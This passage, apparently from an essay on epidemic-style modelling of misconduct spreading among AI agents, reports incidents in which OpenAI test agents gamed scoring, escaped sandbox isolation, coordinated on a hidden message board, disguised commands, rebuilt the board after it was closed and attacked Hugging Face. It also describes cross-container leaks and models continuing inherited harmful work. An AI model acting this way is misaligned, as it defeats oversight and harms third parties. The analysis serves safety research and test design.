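Moltbook is much larger. Shapira and colleagues put it at 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch. That count doesn't show how many agents were active, how many people ran them or who read whom. Passaro and colleagues cite research on Moltbook's hierarchical communities, which suggests that it has hubs, but a public record of posts and replies leaves out most exposures. If an agent reads 50 posts for each one it answers, the record shows 2% of its contacts. A modeller who used only replies would count a fiftieth of the contacts and estimate the risk per contact at 50 times its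 true value. The errors cancel when the two numbers are multiplied to get R. But the modeller might still protect the wrong agents, since those that get the most replies aren't necessarily the most widely read.

### The message board of July 2026

The largest set of population data comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. The agents ran in sandboxes, environments meant to be closed off from the outside. OpenAI also intends most of its agents in training and testing to be isolated from one another. Many of these agents found one another anyway, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned from six days at OpenAI's offices and over a thousand transcripts.

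OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. They seem to have been mostly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Any susceptibility rate calculated from these counts depends on the denominator. Of the agents on the board, 58% joined the attack. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, only 2.3% of all agents did. Neither figure measures how likely an ordinary agent would be to join after seeing the board. The 2.3% figure includes thousands of agents that never saw it, and the 58% figure covers an unusual group. Agents usually came across the board while looking for a way to cheat, often because they had been given an impossible task by mistake. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that such agents may have been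 easier to influence because the board helped to justify what they were already doing.

The growth of the board is just as easy to misread, because many of the agents joined only on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched new batches. Over 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message on 8 July. If that took four hours, membership doubled about every 43 minutes, and at that pace it would have reached 1,200 in a little over seven hours. Activity peaked on 11 July and dropped soon afterwards, partly because many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish.

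The board's activity rises and falls over time like an epidemic, but much of the rise came from new launches and much of the fall from runs ending. Agents whose runs had stopped hadn't recovered or become immune. A modeller who fitted an epidemic equation to the activity could therefore get rates of transmission and recovery that look precise but are misleading. To avoid this error, the modeller would need every agent's start and end time, which the investigators had for the transcripts they studied.

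The agents also produced their own hub. About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined that later coordinated much of the work. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had taken on work that traced back to it, which implies a share between 15% and 49% for the whole group. This agent had the same access as the others when OpenAI launched it, so no one could have used a map drawn in advance to pick it out for protection.

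The board would have scored well on some measures of trust. Agents relied on strangers' findings, and some risked their own scores to run experiments that would give the group information. They also warned newcomers not to look at answers that they thought would lead to disqualification. All this cooperation served a harmful project, which is a good reason to report what agents use trust for as well as how much they trust each other.

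### A channel that came back

According to OpenAI's technical report, the contact network began in May, before the attack, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another in a shared service for installing software.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the board, but they let the test continue |
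| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes the service unavailable |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes the service offline and closes known weaknesses |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents build a new board in a different way, using folder names |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects the activity, links it to Hugging Face and begins to contain it |

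In a simulation on a fixed network, the repairs of 5 and 6 July would have ended the outbreak, because they removed the links that had carried messages. But the agents replaced those links within a day or so of the restart. Some of the agents that built the new board also ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed. Wiping every agent's memory between runs might therefore not return a population to its starting state, because the model itself may have learned from earlier runs.

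Human intervention barely affected the attack while it was under way, whereas in the Code Red model, owners remove machines steadily throughout the outbreak. OpenAI's staff had a chance to stop the testing on 27 June but didn't, and they detected the later activity six days after the attack had ended. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

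This evidence has limits. The data is missing a small part of the agents' communication, and Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent also disguised commands it ran. This happened on a small scale, but a simulation can't be validated against records that the agents can alter, so owners should keep a separate log outside the agents' reach.

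Later findings suggest that the board was not an isolated case. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction of a public wiki with about 18,000 posts from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems. Some of these agents traded answers and ways around restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a message board. Anderson describes how copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. These reports don't show how many agents took part, since one agent can write thousands of posts.

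### Looking for channels before agents do

In an audit published in September 2026, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent checked 14 publicly documented set-ups for testing AI agents to see how common such unplanned channels are. In one of them, a standard tool started each agent's environment in a separate software container but put the containers on the same network. The researchers placed three freshly generated markers in one container and read all three from another.

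Sessions were better separated in a tool called Harbor, which gave each one its own network, and the same kind of transfer failed there. In a third case, two attempts at the same task wrote to the same workspace during scoring, so one could overwrite the other's files. Whether runs are separate therefore depends on details of the set-up that readers wouldn't learn from a published test score.

No AI agent took part in these transfers, and the researchers supplied the address of the other container. The audit therefore shows that information could pass between the containers, but not that an agent would discover how to send it.

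Their other experiment measured what happens after contact. A model with weakened safeguards produced unfinished harmful work in 20 scenarios, such as misusing patient data or altering test results. The researchers then gave this work to other models as their own recent history and told them to continue. For comparison, they also gave the same models a normal task and a direct request to do the harmful work. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model carried out a prohibited action.

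| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | After unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The direct request is a fairer baseline for a claim about contagion than the normal task, which contained no harmful goal. Compared with the direct request, the unsafe work added 5 to 45 percentage points. The Qwen model did nearly anything it was asked, so its 95% is weak evidence of other agents' influence. For the other three models, testing with direct requests alone would have seriously underestimated the danger.

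The form of the unsafe work also mattered. When the researchers cut the unsafe work short, the DeepSeek model never carried out the harmful action, but it stalled or left the task unresolved rather than recovering. The GLM-5.3 Flash model did harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the shortened history still contained a complete command, and in none of the 38 where it broke off in ordinary text or reasoning. A simulation might therefore need a higher transmission rate for ready-made commands than for ideas.

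Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each scenario once per model, with artificial histories that may differ from what agents really pass on. They measured a single step, so they don't know how often a compromised agent would contact others, how many of those would pass the harm on or how soon agents would recover, all of which are needed to calculate R. The low rate of harm on normal tasks is also uncertain, because with no harm in 20 tries, the true rate could be as high as 13.9%.

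Even a failure rate of one in 100,000 tasks would matter in a large population, and ruling it out would take about 300,000 normal tasks without a failure.

### What a forecast would have needed

Anyone forecasting these cases with a simulation would have needed five inputs, and could have measured some of them in advance.

| Input | What the live cases showed | Could it be measured beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
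| Contact network | Agents turned a software service into a message board | Partly. Markers reveal open channels, but not which ones agents will find |
| Susceptibility | The agents that found the board were already looking for a way to cheat | Yes, for known attacks on agents in the same situation |
| Shared weaknesses | Two agents trusted the same account; many agents ran on the same model | Largely, by trying the same attacks on many agents |
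| Adaptation | A tester reworded a refused request; agents replaced a closed board | Only as a minimum, from the best attack found so far |
| Human intervention | Staff saw the board on 27 June but closed the service on 5 July | Roughly, from drills and past incidents |

Susceptibility tests usually give agents tasks that they can complete. The July case suggests that the tests should also include stuck agents, since an agent that can't finish its task has more reason to look for help where it shouldn't. If 2% of ordinary agents and 60% of stuck ones adopt a harmful shortcut, and a tenth of all agents are stuck, the average rate is about 8%, and a test on ordinary agents alone would miss most of that risk.

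A tester can look for shared weaknesses by trying the same 100 attacks on two agents and counting how many succeed against both. If each agent falls for 20 of the attacks and their failures are unrelated, about 4 should succeed against both. If 18 do, the agents have almost the same weaknesses, and using one to check the other adds little safety. Anderson recommends monitoring a population of agents with models from a different family than the agents' own.

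Anderson also distinguishes between misconduct that spreads from agent to agent and misconduct that a shared environment triggers in many agents at once. The impossible tasks in July were one such trigger, because agents given them often began looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. The board then gave them better methods and a common target. To separate the two effects, a tester could launch pairs of agents with the same task and cut off one of each pair, chosen at random, from the shared service. If the connected and disconnected agents cheat equally often, contact isn't the cause.

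Delays in the human response are easy to include in a simulation and make a large difference. Eight days passed between the alert of 27 June and the closure of the service. If the number of compromised agents doubled daily, it would grow 256-fold in that time, so a small error in the assumed delay could outweigh any improvement in the trust rule. A drill gives a rough estimate of the delay, although staff who expect a drill will probably react faster than to a real alert.

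Adaptation is the hardest to forecast, because a modeller can simulate only the reworded messages and new channels that somebody has thought of or that live agents happen to find during testing. A forecast should therefore state its conditions, such as "if no new channel appears, fewer than 10% of unprotected agents will be compromised". If agents open a new channel, the modeller should report that the condition failed. The modeller should also count how often such conditions fail, because a model that is accurate only under conditions that rarely hold is of little use to an owner.

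### The test that nobody has run

None of the live studies compared a published forecast with what happened at different levels of coverage. Wu and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary the network, the starting agents and the defences, and track what each agent reads and does. To test herd immunity, the experiment would also include the never-protected group proposed earlier for the file-sharing workflows, and a forecast that the modeller can't revise afterwards.

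The modeller would first set up a sandbox of perhaps 60 agents running on several models. The agents would do ordinary work for a few weeks to build up memories, habits and contacts, as Microsoft's agents did. The modeller would then save the whole population and copy it, so that the test of each level of coverage could start with the same agents and the same memories, which isn't possible with towns in a vaccine trial. The modeller would still need a few different starting populations, because copies of one can't show how much populations vary.

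Next, the modeller would use markers to search for open channels and measure susceptibility on separate copies of the agents. With these inputs, the simulation would predict the risk to unprotected agents at each level of coverage. Before the live runs began, the modeller would publish the predictions with their margins of error, alongside a rival forecast that assumes no indirect protection. The table shows an invented example of a result.

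| Coverage | Simulation's forecast | Forecast without indirect protection | Observed risk to unprotected agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% | 68% |
| 25% | 52% | 70% | 60% |
| 50% | 25% | 70% | 49% |
| 75% | 5% | 70% | 30% |

The population in this example has indirect protection, since the risk to unprotected agents falls by more than half. But the simulation is off by 15 percentage points on average, only slightly better than the rival forecast, which is off by 18. An owner who relied on the simulation and protected 75% of agents would expect the rest to face a 5% risk, when their actual risk would be 30%.

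The number of populations matters more than the number of agents in each. When harm in a run either spreads widely or dies out at once, the agents' outcomes are so closely linked that 60 agents provide little more information than one observation. If half of the populations have an outbreak, 10 runs at a given level of coverage give a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. With 40 runs the margin is about 15 points, and testing four levels of coverage would need 160 runs.

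For safety, the live runs should use a harmless instruction that copies itself, in a sandbox whose outer boundary someone has tested. *Mind Viruses* found that harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones, so this instruction may spread more easily than a harmful one would. The modeller could correct for this by first measuring how easily both kinds spread in small, closed groups. After the main runs, a separate team should be free to change the attack, and the modeller should publish a new forecast before seeing the team's changes.

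Owners of real platforms could learn something similar from safeguards they already plan to introduce. An owner could divide the platform into groups that rarely interact and give a new filter to a different, randomly chosen share of the agents in each. If an attack comes during the rollout, the owner can compare how unprotected agents fared in groups with high and low coverage. There may be no attack in that time, and some agents stay exposed for longer than if every agent got the filter on the same day. But many rollouts are already gradual, and choosing the order at random adds almost no work.
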